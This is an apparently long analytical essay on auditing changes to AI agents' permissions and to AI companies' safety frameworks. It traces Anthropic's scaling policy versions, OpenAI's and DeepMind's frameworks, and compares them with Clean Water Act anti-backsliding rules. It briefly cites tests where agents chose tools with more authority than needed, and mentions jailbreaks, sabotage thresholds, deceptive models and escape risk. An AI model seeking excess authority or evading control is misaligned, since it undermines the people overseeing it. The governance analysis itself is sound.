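The number of past leases is an unreliable guide to what an agent needs. Agents often ask for too much authority. In a test with 544 scenarios that Parkinson and colleagues cite, 6 of 11 models chose a tool with more authority than necessary in over 30% of cases. Counting a person's past approvals would be no better, because the software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts out of habit or under time pressure. An audit should at least check whether the agent used each leased permission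 and whether a weaker one would have been enough.

Granting permissions afresh keeps old grants from accumulating, but the settings that control those grants can still loosen over time. When a fifth of tasks lack a permission they need, people will ask for looser settings. On Noyan's test tasks, moving from the recommended settings to the loosest ones cut the share of such tasks from 21% to 16%, but raised the average weight of unneeded permissions from 0.53 to 0.97 points. A company could loosen its settings this much in several small steps, each in response to real complaints. It could detect the change by running every new version on the same labelled tasks and comparing the results with those of the first version.

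Expanding an agent's permissions whenever the user approves a request offers the least protection here, because users turn a repeated request into a standing rule as soon as they get tired of it. Anthropic's software partly reverses this by suspending any standing rule broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary programs while the automated reviewer is on. The suspended rules apply again when the user turns the reviewer off.

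Michael and Roesner found that commercial agents let users change an agent's permissions later, an option that most of the 21 research proposals they surveyed overlook. But few people will review old approvals without a reminder. Expiry dates would provide one, though if renewing a permission takes a single click, most users will probably renew it as readily as they approved it. A renewal request would be harder to approve without thinking if it listed everything the agent can now do, and if permissions the agent hadn't used since the last renewal lapsed by default.

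## What successive versions of AI companies' safety frameworks changed

Before comparing versions of a safety framework, an auditor has to turn the prose into lists. An agent's owner can skip this step when comparing the agent's present permissions with its original ones, because both are already lists.

The auditor starts with the first version and lists each commitment separately, noting what the company must do, what triggers the duty and which exceptions apply. The auditor then finds the clause in the current version that covers the same subject and marks how it differs. After this comparison, the auditor reads the versions in between to learn when each change happened and what reason the company gave. Last, the auditor lists the commitments in the current version that have no counterpart in the first, since the earlier steps would miss these additions.

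| Mark | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Kept | The duty, its trigger and its exceptions are the same |
| Tightened | The company must do more, or must act sooner |
| Loosened | The company may do something it previously ruled out |
| Made conditional | The duty now depends on something else, such as what competitors do |
| Moved | The clause is now in another document, or is now a recommendation |
| Dropped | Nothing in the current text replaces it |

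A clause can receive more than one mark. Let F_0 be the set of actions that the first version rules out, and F_n the set that the current version rules out. In a pure tightening, F_n contains all of F_0 and more. In a pure loosening, F_0 contains all of F_n and more. Many edits are neither, because they rule out some new actions while allowing others that were previously ruled out. The auditor should record both effects, since nobody has a way to weigh a stricter audit against a weaker promise to pause.

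### Where a redline misleads

Companies often publish a *redline*, a copy of the new version that marks every insertion and deletion since the previous one. Reading a redline is a form of step review, and it can make a change look larger or smaller than it is.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has had nine versions since September 2023. Version 3.3 required the company to show its full, unredacted risk reports to all staff with regular clearance. The latest, version 3.4, requires it to show them to at least 200 employees, which appears in the redline as a loosening. But version 3.4 is stricter than version 2.2, from a year earlier. Under 2.2, most staff with regular clearance received only summaries of the equivalent reports, and a smaller group received lightly redacted reports. Under 3.4, all staff with regular clearance receive the lightly redacted reports.

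In its notes on each version, Anthropic (2026) provides redlines for most of the smaller updates but not for versions 2.0 and 3.0, which changed the most. A redline of a complete rewrite would be hard to read, though. Anthropic also keeps a changelog, which describes eleven changes in version 2.0 but omits a broader exception to the promise to pause, which turned out to matter more than most of the eleven. An auditor therefore needs the full texts, including copies of old versions in case a company edits its framework without saying so.

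### Anthropic's promise to pause

| Commitment | Earlier text | Version 3.4 (July 2026) | Marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Pause whenever safeguards fall behind | Delay in two situations that depend on competitors | Loosened, made conditional |
| Security | Protect against most thieves now, and against states once models are capable enough | Keep the present protection; the higher level is a recommendation to the industry | Kept for now, moved for later |
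| Capability thresholds | Several levels, some with specific safeguards attached | Fewer levels with longer definitions | Mixed |
| Outside review | Expert advice and a yearly check of procedures | The yearly check, plus full review of some risk reports | Mostly tightened |

Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* calls the commitment to pause "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the first version. Under this commitment, the company would stop scaling up its models, or delay their release, whenever it could not comply with the safety procedures for their level.

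The promise had an exception from the start. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, that the first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version broadened the exception to let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent protection and so posed a serious risk to the world. A rival's carelessness is much more common than an imminent global catastrophe. The new exception was in a footnote, and many readers continued to regard the promise as binding.

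The main text of version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) was still demanding. If a model needed stronger safeguards than the company had ready, Anthropic would first look for temporary measures that gave the same level of assurance. If none were adequate, it would withdraw the model from use or, if the problem was security, delete its weights. It would also stop training any model of equal or greater capability until the required security was in place.

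Version 3.0 removed these clauses in February 2026. The current text, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), creates a duty to delay only for "highly capable" models, those that pass the threshold for automating AI research. Even then, it depends on the competition:

| Situation | Must Anthropic delay if its safeguards fall short? |
|---|---|
| No competitor will soon have such a model | Yes, for as long as Anthropic believes it has a significant lead |
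| Every competitor that has one, or soon will, can make a strong case that it is safe | Yes, until Anthropic matches their overall reduction of risk |
| At least one such competitor cannot make that case | No |
| The evidence is unclear | Anthropic uses its best judgment |

One careless competitor is therefore enough to remove the duty. Williams and Freund describe the change as a reversal. Anthropic used to start with strong future safeguards, which it could lower if others did not keep up. It now starts with weaker ones and must strengthen them only if others strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

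An audit that recorded only that exceptions have become more normal would miss that they have also become harder to make quietly. Under version 2.2, using the exception required Anthropic to acknowledge the overall risk from AI and to press the US government for regulation. Anthropic must now also publish an analysis of its competitors' safeguards and the benefits of continuing. If the comparison with competitors plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that oversees the company, must both approve the report.

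In version 3.1 of its safety framework, Anthropic added that it remained free to pause in other circumstances, and the current text says it would "strongly consider" doing so. Neither statement requires it to pause, and Anthropic called the edit a clarification.

### Security now and security later

Anthropic groups its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-3 is meant to stop most attackers, including criminal groups and corporate spies, from stealing a model's weights. It does not cover governments that target the company specifically.

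Anthropic narrowed its security standard in May 2025, the same month it first put the standard into effect. Until then, the only insiders the standard explicitly excluded were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Version 2.2 excluded all state-compromised insiders and all sophisticated ones. Anthropic defined a sophisticated insider as someone who had continuing access to the systems that process model weights or could request temporary access, so the exclusion covered the employees best placed to steal the weights.

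This change loosened the framework, though perhaps for good reason. Anthropic called it a minor revision and argued that dangerous use of a model by many people was more likely to come from a *jailbreak*, a trick that gets around a model's refusals, than from theft, and that few employees were capable of stealing a model anyway.

Version 2.2 was stricter about future models that could dramatically speed up AI progress. They would need at least ASL-4 security, which would protect their weights from hostile states. Version 3.0 moved this protection into Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry, where it is called RAND Security Level 4 after the research organisation that defined it. Anthropic does not promise to reach that level on its own.

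Williams and Freund emphasise that Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguard in version 3.0. It loosened only the requirements for protections it had not yet built. The ASL-3 protections stayed in force, and the company committed to keeping them at least as strong. It also promised to make a significant effort to match any competitor's safeguard that works better and costs no more to implement, though it would not necessarily delay a model to do so.

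Protection against insiders also returned, though not as a firm duty. Anthropic now recommends that developers of models that can automate AI research guard against malicious employees with the highest level of access, including the chief executive. At that threshold, Anthropic itself plans to keep central records of all critical development work and use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour. Someone who read only the May 2025 and February 2026 versions would not see that insiders once had a larger place in the standard itself.

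### Thresholds that were added, removed and rewritten

Changes to thresholds are harder to classify because a new definition can be stricter in one respect and looser in another. The threshold for AI that does AI research has changed most often.

| Version | What counts as reaching the threshold |
|---|---|
| 2.0 (October 2024) | AI that can significantly advance AI development |
| 2.1 (March 2025) | Two levels: AI that can fully replace an entry-level, remote-only researcher, and AI that can fit two years of typical progress into one |
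| 3.0 (February 2026) | Only the second level |
| 3.1 (April 2026) | The same, but "progress" explicitly means AI capabilities overall, not the productivity of researchers |
| 3.4 (July 2026) | AI that can replace Anthropic's entire research staff at a competitive cost, or a doubling of progress that AI plausibly caused |

The first row was itself an addition, so the early changes mostly tightened the framework. Version 3.0 loosened it by removing the entry-level researcher threshold. It also removed a commitment that, once a model reached that threshold, Anthropic would develop an argument explaining how it had reduced the risks from misaligned models to acceptable levels. Two weeks earlier, on February 10, 2026, Anthropic had announced that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not reached the threshold, but that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult".

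Anthropic kept reporting on sabotage risk, though the timing looks bad. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 the same day, and version 3.0 introduced a new threshold for AI systems that could sabotage important work, along with regular risk reports that cover it. The company still has to describe the danger but no longer has to show that it is acceptable.

The remaining level also changed. In version 2.2, Anthropic estimated that *effective compute*, a measure that combines computing power with improvements in method, had grown about 35-fold a year from 2018 to 2024. Two years of progress in one year would mean growth of 35², or roughly 1,000-fold. Version 3.4 instead requires progress to be twice as fast as both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest extended rate it has seen without such help. The fastest rate within a period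 cannot be lower than the period's average, so if progress is measured in the same way, the comparison with the fastest rate can only raise the threshold or leave it unchanged.

Suppose capabilities used to advance by 10 points a year. Progress from other sources then slows, so the rate without AI would be only 4 points, but AI tools keep it at 10. AI has made progress 2.5 times as fast as it would have been, but the threshold is still not met because the rate has not doubled from its past level of 10. Anthropic made this explicit in version 3.4, reasoning that steady progress suggests a continuing trend rather than a runaway one. The threshold would also not have been met under the 2025 definition, which compared total progress with the past too, although a redline makes the change look like a new exemption.

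In version 3.3, Anthropic also rewrote its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. The 2025 text described a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists coming close to a world-class state weapons programme. The current text describes a well-funded team using AI in place of one of the few hundred leading specialists to make a weapon whose effects could be at least comparable to those of COVID-19. The newer text is more specific, but specialists would have to judge which threshold a model would reach first, so the change should be marked "direction unclear". The current text no longer includes radiological and nuclear weapons, which the earlier thresholds covered.

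Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists policy changes since the previous report in February. They cover the two rewritten thresholds, the cut-off dates for risk reports, the rules on redaction, and governance and review. Because the list starts in February, it doesn't show how the thresholds compare with those of 2023 or 2025. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that the definitions have become more detailed and finds it odd that cyberattacks are not among the core threats. Anthropic had listed cyber operations in 2025 as a capability to watch, without a formal threshold, and removed them in version 3.0.

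One of the largest changes is in a definition, where it is easy to miss. Anthropic (2023) gave "thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage" as examples of a catastrophe. Version 2.2 had no such definition in its glossary. In version 3.4, a footnote describes catastrophic risks as the most severe potential harms, such as threats to human existence or the "fundamental destabilization of global systems". An accident that killed 5,000 people would clearly have qualified in 2023 but might not now. The individual thresholds still determine most of what Anthropic must do, but every clause that mentions catastrophic risk depends partly on this footnote.

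### More outside review, with conditions

Outside review has mostly become stricter. Version 2.0 of Anthropic's safety framework introduced outside expert advice on the company's assessments of its models and safeguards. By version 2.2, the company had also committed to hiring a third party about once a year to check whether it had followed its own procedures. That commitment remains, but the check doesn't cover whether the company's decisions were sound.

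Version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework added a review of the decisions themselves. Outside experts receive a risk report with almost nothing removed, and Anthropic asks them to publish their view of the report's evidence, reasoning and redactions within 30 days. The reviewing organisation must not have a financial interest in Anthropic. The review is compulsory only if the report both covers a highly capable model and has a public version that omits too much for readers to judge its conclusions.

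Anthropic tightened this rule in version 3.2 by letting the Long-Term Benefit Trust request a review in other cases and requiring the trust to approve the reviewers. Version 3.4 allowed several reviewers to divide up a report, as long as at least one sees each section. This could bring in better specialists, but no single outsider would have to judge the whole report.

Anthropic weakened one smaller clause of its framework and removed another. In 2025 it promised to seek outside experts' advice when assessing models, but now it says it will "usually" seek outside feedback on a risk report. It had also promised to notify the US government when a model needed more than ASL-2 protection, and version 3.4 has no such clause. That duty may have moved to the separate document Anthropic now keeps for its legal obligations, so an auditor would have to check that document before marking the clause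 as dropped.

### Goals that leave the roadmap

Some of Anthropic's former requirements for itself now resemble the goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list introduced in version 3.0 of its safety framework. The company grades its own progress on these goals and says they are not hard commitments. It says it will "strive to avoid" making a goal easier just because the company cannot achieve it.

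Anthropic also removes goals from the roadmap when it completes them, so a missing goal may not have been abandoned. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) keeps the old wording of completed or substantially changed goals. One goal, from February 2026 with a deadline of January 1, 2027, was to build an internal method for finding jailbreaks that was at least as good as the combined efforts of everyone in Anthropic's *bug bounty*, a programme that pays outsiders to find flaws. Anthropic recorded the goal as complete on October 6, 2026, and removed it from the roadmap 13 days later.

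An auditor comparing two copies of the roadmap might mark that goal as dropped, and would need the archive to mark it correctly as "completed, according to the company". Similarly, after Anthropic launched ambitious security research projects, it replaced the goal of launching them with more detailed goals. The policy's main web page, which Anthropic (2026) last updated on December 2, still lists version 3.4 as the current policy.

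### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and the second in April 2025. The marks for the same four commitments are similarly mixed.

| Commitment | December 2023 | April 2025 | Marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Stop developing a model whose risk remains critical after safeguards | Halt development at the critical level until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards; it may adjust requirements if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable ones | Kept in part, made conditional |
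| Security | Stronger security for high-risk models | Stronger security for models with high capability | Kept |
| Capability thresholds | Cyberattacks, persuasion, autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and AI that improves itself | Some added, some moved |
| Outside review | Independent parties audit the evaluations | Outside testing where OpenAI considers it warranted and feasible | Loosened |

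To use the new exception, OpenAI would have to confirm that the risk had really changed, say publicly that it was adjusting its requirements, judge that doing so would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. OpenAI also moved persuasion to its usage policies and other rules rather than dropping it.

One apparent loosening of OpenAI's framework is partly a change in what it measures. The first version rated the risk left after safeguards and allowed release only if that risk was medium or lower. The second rates what the model can do, and allows the release of a model with high capability if safeguards sufficiently reduce the danger. The labels therefore can't be compared directly. OpenAI revised the framework again in 2026, so these marks cover only the first part of its history.

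Google DeepMind published the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. In the second version, in February 2025, the company added recommended security levels for its thresholds and a section on models that might deceive their overseers. It also weakened its commitment to act alone by making its adoption of the framework's measures partly dependent on whether other developers adopted similar ones. In the third version, in September 2025, it added a threshold for harmful manipulation and extended safety reviews to some large-scale uses of models within the company.

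Between October 2024 and April 2025, all three companies made some safeguards depend on their competitors. At the end of that period, Anthropic's footnote would have looked fairly normal next to the other companies' frameworks, but comparing each framework with its first version would have revealed the shift they shared.

### A yardstick of 65 criteria

A clause-by-clause audit still checks only what the first version covered, so it misses what the company left out at the start. An auditor can find those omissions by using a fixed outside standard. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria from risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria cover how a company identifies risks, analyses them, reduces them and organises responsibility for them.

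The twelve frameworks scored between 8% and 35%. A company that matched the best framework on each criterion would have scored 52%. Almost none of the companies stated in numbers how much risk they would accept, specified the capabilities at which they would pause development, or searched systematically for unknown risks.

The criteria do not come from any company's policy, so a company can't raise its score by rewriting its own definition of success. However, the assessment grades documents, so a company can score higher by writing more. The choice of criteria also reflects the assessors' view that methods from fields such as aviation and nuclear power suit AI.

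These scores come from a single round, before version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, so they don't show how the frameworks changed over time. Scoring the 2023 text and version 3.4 on the same 65 criteria would measure the change in Anthropic's policy. Anthropic would probably lose points on pausing and gain some for its risk reports, so the separate scores would be more useful than the total.

### Commitments and conduct

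A company can act more strictly than its policy requires. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed the first stage of training its next major model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve its security and the model's alignment. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that no particular incident prompted the delay. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models. Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause nine months earlier, and had never publicly invoked that promise to stop training while it was in force. Amodei (2026) calls the new steps voluntary in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, and the company can end a voluntary delay whenever it chooses.

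Outside review has also gone further than the rules required. In February 2026 Anthropic said that its models did not yet need outside review, but METR reviewed part of that month's risk report anyway. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR objects that the report's argument overlooks how much AI could speed up research before automating it completely. METR's review also takes into account corrections it expected Anthropic to make.

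A company's conduct can also fall short of its framework. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap in Anthropic's protections on the platforms where contractors rate its models' answers. The gap was still open when Anthropic published its February report, which had not considered those platforms. The company later raised its assessment of the risk at that time from "very low" to "low". Williams and Freund were right that version 3.0 left the existing safeguards in place on paper, but comparing the texts could not have revealed that one of those safeguards was switched off on those platforms.

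Companies sometimes revise a framework to match what they have already done. In the policy's first year, Anthropic finished one set of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline. The next version extended the interval to six months and dropped a required safety buffer that some of Anthropic's tests had not been designed to establish. Anthropic reported both lapses itself and gave sensible reasons for the changes, including that the short deadline had led to rushed testing. Still, an auditor should note when a company loosens a rule just after breaking it, because the new version makes the old conduct look compliant.

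A dropped clause may also have been impossible to carry out. When it announced version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) argued that a company could not implement the highest safeguards alone. It cited RAND's view that Security Level 5, meant to stop the most capable state attackers, is "currently not possible". Williams and Freund largely accept the argument, and prefer an honest statement of limits to a promise that the company would not keep. They add that Anthropic had a reason not to admit reaching burdensome thresholds.

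However, RAND's evidence concerns Level 5, while the minimum Anthropic had set for its most advanced models, and then moved to its recommendations, corresponds to Level 4. The evidence is relevant because Anthropic had expected that it might need a higher level, but it doesn't show that the minimum was unworkable. An auditor can record the company's reason for dropping each clause and check whether the evidence concerns that clause or a stricter one.

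## Ratchet rules and the freedom to loosen a commitment

A ratchet rule applies when someone proposes a change, whereas an auditor marks a clause as loosened after the company has changed it. Under the rule, the company may tighten its standard whenever it likes, but any loosening has to pass a stricter test.

| Grade of ratchet | What a company must do before it loosens a standard |
|---|---|
| Outright ban | Nothing it does is enough |
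| Heavier burden of proof | Show that one of a few listed reasons applies, with evidence |
| Outside consent | Persuade someone it doesn't control, such as a regulator or a court |
| Waiting period | Announce the change and wait, perhaps for 90 days, before it takes effect |

A waiting period is the mildest grade because a determined company can simply wait, but it gives employees, customers and critics time to object.

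Suppose the chatbot company starts with a minimum safety score of 85 and later raises it to 88. If its rule is anchored to the original baseline, the company is free to return to 85. Under an outright ratchet, every improvement permanently raises the reference point, so the company can't go below 88 again.

An outright ratchet on a written policy requires each version to rule out everything the previous version did. If F_t is the set of actions that version t rules out, F_t must contain F_{t−1}. The latest version must then rule out everything the first one did. Reviewing each step against a ratchet therefore protects the whole series, because the margin for loosening at each step is zero.

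An outright ban on loosening commitments would block many sensible amendments that tighten some requirements and loosen others. For example, a company might want to replace four quick tests a year with two thorough ones. The ban would block this even if every expert thought it safer, because the company would no longer have to test every quarter. Ratchet rules that have to work for decades therefore tend to have exceptions.

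### The Clean Water Act

American factories and sewage works need a permit to discharge waste into rivers, and the permit limits how much of each pollutant they may release. In 1987 Congress added an "anti-backsliding" rule to the Clean Water Act that restricts weakening these limits when a permit is renewed or changed. The rule is section 402(o) of the Act and appears in *Title 33—Navigation and Navigable Waters* of the U.S. Code.

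The rule protects two kinds of limit. The first is a limit that an official set by professional judgment because the industry had no national standard yet. If a weaker national standard is adopted later, the factory must still meet the stricter limit. The second is a limit that officials derived from a state's own standards, such as those for the quality of a particular river.

Congress listed several exceptions, and most have a fairly clear purpose.

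| Exception | Likely purpose |
|---|---|
| The facility has changed substantially | The old limit was meant for a different plant |
| New information would have justified a weaker limit at the start | Officials can correct a decision they made in ignorance |
| Officials made a technical or legal mistake | Nobody should have to keep an error |
| Events outside the permit holder's control leave no reasonable remedy | A flood is not the factory's fault |
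| The holder installed and properly ran the required equipment but still missed the limit | The law doesn't demand the impossible |

Another exception covers permits modified under certain other parts of the Act. Neither this exception nor the one for mistakes applies to limits based on water quality.

Congress allowed pollution limits to be weakened only in narrow cases. A new fact about the river can justify a weaker limit, but revised regulations, guidance and test methods don't count as new information. A factory that tried and failed to meet its limit may get a weaker one, but no weaker than the level it achieved. New information can justify redistributing a river's permitted pollution only if the total discharged goes down, and a factory can't claim the share of a neighbour that closed for unrelated reasons.

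No exception allows a limit weaker than the current national standard for the industry, or one that would make the river violate its water quality standard. EPA's *NPDES Permit Writers' Manual* (2010) gives the example of a factory that has a limit of 60 milligrams of suspended solids per litre but discharges 100 and wants a limit to match. New modelling shows that the river, which currently fails its standard, would meet it with a limit of 75. Officials may raise the limit to 75, but not to 100.

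The same section of the Act also requires outside consent to loosen some timetables. If, by January 2019, a court order or settlement had already set a polluter's timetable for meeting its limits, a newer state schedule can't make that timetable less strict unless the parties and the court agree.

The anti-backsliding rule has exceptions. Elder, in *Interim Guidance on Implementation of Section 402(o) Anti-backsliding Rules*, explains that Congress combined parts of two bills that are hard to reconcile. The EPA decided that a permit holder could qualify under either of two sets of exceptions. Under one set, a factory's discharge limit on a polluted river can be loosened if the state stops designating the river for the use it fails to support, because this loosens the standard behind the limit.

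A ratchet rule can also fail to cover vague duties. LexBlog describes a case, NWEA v. DEQ, in which officials deleted an open-ended duty concerning the condition of the receiving water. An environmental group called this backsliding, but the court allowed it because the permit's limits on the discharge itself had not changed. An AI company under a ratchet could exploit both gaps, either by keeping its thresholds unchanged but rewriting the definition of catastrophic risk they depend on, or by deleting promises too vague to count as limits.

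### The case for freedom to revise

Holden Karnofsky worked with METR in 2023 to develop the idea behind Anthropic's policy and later led the drafting of version 3.0 at the company. He defends dropping the promise to pause, and his arguments apply to ratchets on safety frameworks in general.

Karnofsky argues that companies made their early promises without knowing enough to choose them well. Anthropic's policy implied that it would eventually protect its model weights from state-backed hackers. He sees no plausible way to do that within about two years except by pausing development, perhaps for years. He also suspects that the focus on model weights drew effort away from duller security work that would have protected the company against more kinds of attack.

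The early policies also assumed that it would be clear when a model became dangerous. In May 2025 Anthropic strengthened its safeguards because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk from biological and chemical weapons was low. More than nine months later, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky expects that companies will go for long periods unable to prove either that future models are safe or that they are dangerous.

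His second argument is that one company can't do much by binding itself. If Anthropic stopped while its models were in the grey zone, outsiders would probably think it was raising a false alarm, and its competitors would carry on with more money and recruits. He doesn't rule out a pause by one company, but thinks its value would depend on politics and evidence that nobody can specify in advance.

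Karnofsky also argues that making promises irrevocable discourages people from making strong ones. He says he would have pushed for a far less ambitious first version if he had expected people to treat any later loosening as dishonourable. Severe consequences can also distort a company's judgment. Staff at Anthropic knew that declaring a model over a threshold might force a damaging pause, and Karnofsky says he felt pressure to conclude that the model was not over it, although he doesn't think the company made any unreasonable calls.

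Karnofsky still wants changes to face some friction, and notes that this one took about a year. But he wants critics to judge a change on its merits, without the presumption against loosening that a ratchet imposes.

### The case for promises that hold

The objection to Anthropic loosening its promise to pause is that other people had relied on the promise. Few critics argued that the company should pause just because it once said it would. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thanks the company for announcing the change openly instead of breaking the promise later.

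Oliver Habryka, who runs an online forum where much of this debate took place, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. He says some told him they were ready to pause if they couldn't keep out state-backed hackers. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, another critic whom thezvi quotes, says the company and its staff used the promises to dismiss criticism, recruit people who cared about safety, and argue for voluntary commitments when governments might have considered stricter laws. He points out that a commitment is useful only if others can rely on it when circumstances are unfavourable.

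Anthropic had always reserved the right to amend the policy. The critics reply that, in that case, it should have called its promises "intentions". They also distinguish adjusting a safeguard as the company learned more, which readers could have expected, from removing the rule that linked danger to a pause.

Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, concedes that much of the original text, and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024, presented "a much more ironclad view" of the commitments than version 3.0 does, and that this showed poor judgment. But he says no version made clear what a "commitment" meant in a document that everyone expected to change. He also thinks the new policy is better, partly because it gives outsiders more substance to criticise.

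Under the old policy, a model that crossed a threshold could set off an alarm. Chris Painter of METR warned that without such thresholds, danger could rise slowly with no single moment that alarms anyone. His concern applies to any series of small changes.

### Would a ratchet with exceptions have allowed the change?

Karnofsky's argument about ignorance is a good reason for exceptions, but it doesn't show that a company should be free to loosen a promise for any reason. The Clean Water Act makes an exception when information that was unavailable at the start would have justified a weaker limit then.

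The promise of security against states would probably fail that test. Karnofsky says he already thought such security was unachievable if powerful AI arrived soon, but considered it worth starting from a shared view that it was desirable. He was surprised by how firmly people took the promise. He also says that the poor prospects for regulation were not a recent discovery. On his account, the main obstacles were foreseeable, and Anthropic could have written them into the first version as conditions. His discovery that evidence of danger stays ambiguous for so long is much more plausibly new information.

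The exception for those who try and fail only partly fits Anthropic's case. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards in version 3.0, much as a factory is held to the level it has achieved. But a factory has to install the equipment and run it properly before it can ask for relief, whereas Anthropic loosened its future requirements before they applied. The exception for events outside the holder's control might cover reckless competitors, if Anthropic could show that it had no reasonable remedy.

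An AI company under such a rule would also lack the most important part of the water law, a minimum standard set by someone else. Officials can check whether the river would still meet its standard at 75 milligrams per litre, but an AI company has no comparable standard for judging how far it can safely loosen a commitment.

The claim that ratchets discourage strong promises has some support in water law. *Antibacksliding*, a legal article, tells permit holders to be increasingly wary of the limits they agree to. This advice is evidence of caution, but it doesn't show that limits have become weaker. The effect should be stronger for voluntary policies, because an AI company can respond to a ratchet by promising less, while a factory that dislikes its limit still needs a permit.

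Loosening a commitment might reduce risk more if the company is more likely to keep the weaker promise. Suppose a strong promise would cut some risk by 50%, but the company has only a 20% chance of keeping it when doing so becomes expensive. A modest promise would cut the risk by 15%, and the company has a 90% chance of keeping it. The expected reduction is 10% for the strong promise and 13.5% for the modest one. The modest promise also gives outsiders something they can plan around.

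However, a strong promise can do good before anyone breaks it. Karnofsky believes the old policy got many departments at Anthropic to cooperate on jailbreak protections that the company would not otherwise have achieved. He thinks this worked because the goal was ambitious but achievable, and doubts that the threat of a pause was the reason. If he is right, a company could keep its ambitious targets as goals it can revise, and apply a ratchet only to a few duties it is confident it can meet, such as publishing risk reports or keeping its present safeguards.

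thezvi expects Anthropic to use its rivals' behaviour as an excuse to continue almost regardless of risk, and promises to admit the error if the company ever pauses for an extended period at significant cost. Even a pause like that wouldn't answer the complaint about reliance, because nobody outside the company could have counted on it in advance.

### When a rival releases the risk first

Karnofsky's second argument, that one company's restraint may achieve little, also underlies clauses that let a company relax its safeguards when a competitor has already created a similar danger. These clauses rely on *marginal risk*, the risk a model adds to a baseline, rather than the total risk. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published frameworks referred, explicitly or implicitly, to marginal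 risk relative to competitors' models.

Anthropic justified the clause in version 2.2 by saying that if a rival already posed a serious risk, the increase due to Anthropic would be "small". OpenAI's reason was that another company's unprotected model would limit how much OpenAI's safeguards could reduce risk. Williams and colleagues think that saving the time and money safeguards take is also a likely motive, although no framework mentions it.

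The effective standard in Meta's 2025 framework could loosen without any change to the text. The framework set thresholds by whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, meaning that the catastrophe would not happen without that model. If two companies released equally dangerous models, it is possible that neither would count as the unique cause. An auditor checking clause by clause would mark the threshold as kept, and a ratchet on the text would not prevent the loosening.

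The Frontier Model Forum's *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks* describes how the industry sees the choice. The Forum is an association of AI companies that includes Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

| Baseline | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Static: risk as it stood at a fixed date, such as 2023 | Clear and consistent | May handicap a careful company while others proceed, and ignores changes in the world |
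| Marginal: what the model adds to present risk | Adapts as threats and tools change | Small increases can add up, which the Forum calls "risk creep" |

A company can use both a fixed baseline and one that moves with the industry. Anthropic judged a model's dangerous capabilities against what people could do in 2023, but took competitors into account when deciding which safeguards to require. The Frontier Model Forum leaves the choice open and suggests that developers could promise safeguards as strict as the current industry baseline and share enough information to make the comparison possible. That promise would stop a company from having weaker safeguards than its competitors, but the whole industry could still weaken its safeguards together.

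Under a competitor clause, the most careless company can lower the standard for everyone else, but comparisons with an industry can also raise standards. In European transport regulation, a principle known by its French initials, GAMAB, requires that a new system be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. This creates a ratchet for the whole industry, because each safer system raises the standard for the next.

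### When total risk would really stay the same

Before using such a clause, a company would have to establish that a rival's model had crossed a dangerous threshold, that the rival lacked equivalent safeguards, and that relaxing its own safeguards would not meaningfully raise the total risk. Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can do this reliably. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards before it had determined whether the model needed them, and a company knows much less about its rivals' models. Some safeguards are confidential, and outsiders can't always infer them from a model's behaviour.

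Even with perfect information, the total stays the same only under certain conditions. For deliberate misuse, such as building a biological weapon, criminals must know about the rival's unprotected model, be able to switch to it easily, and find two unprotected models no more useful than one. Williams and colleagues consider the first two questionable and the third unlikely, because models with different strengths can help with different parts of a task.

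For accidents, the argument is weaker still. If a rival's chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, a second company that relaxes its safeguards to match puts its own users at risk as well as the rival's. The risk of losing control can also add up across companies. If each of two models independently has a 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one does is 1.99%, almost double the chance for a single model.

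Karnofsky's argument about acting alone is strongest where an attacker could easily switch to a rival company. A company that protects its own users from accidents reduces harm whatever its rivals do, so it has less reason to make those protections conditional on rivals doing the same.

### Small increases across an industry

Safeguards could erode suddenly. Suppose six companies each have a chatbot that refuses 90 of every 100 harmful requests, and one of them releases a version that refuses only 60. If the other five may relax their safeguards as long as they remain more protective than the worst, they could all drop to 61. The average would fall from 90 to about 61 because of one company's decision. OpenAI's clause also requires that overall risk not meaningfully increase, which should prevent this if the company applies the condition honestly and can measure the increase.

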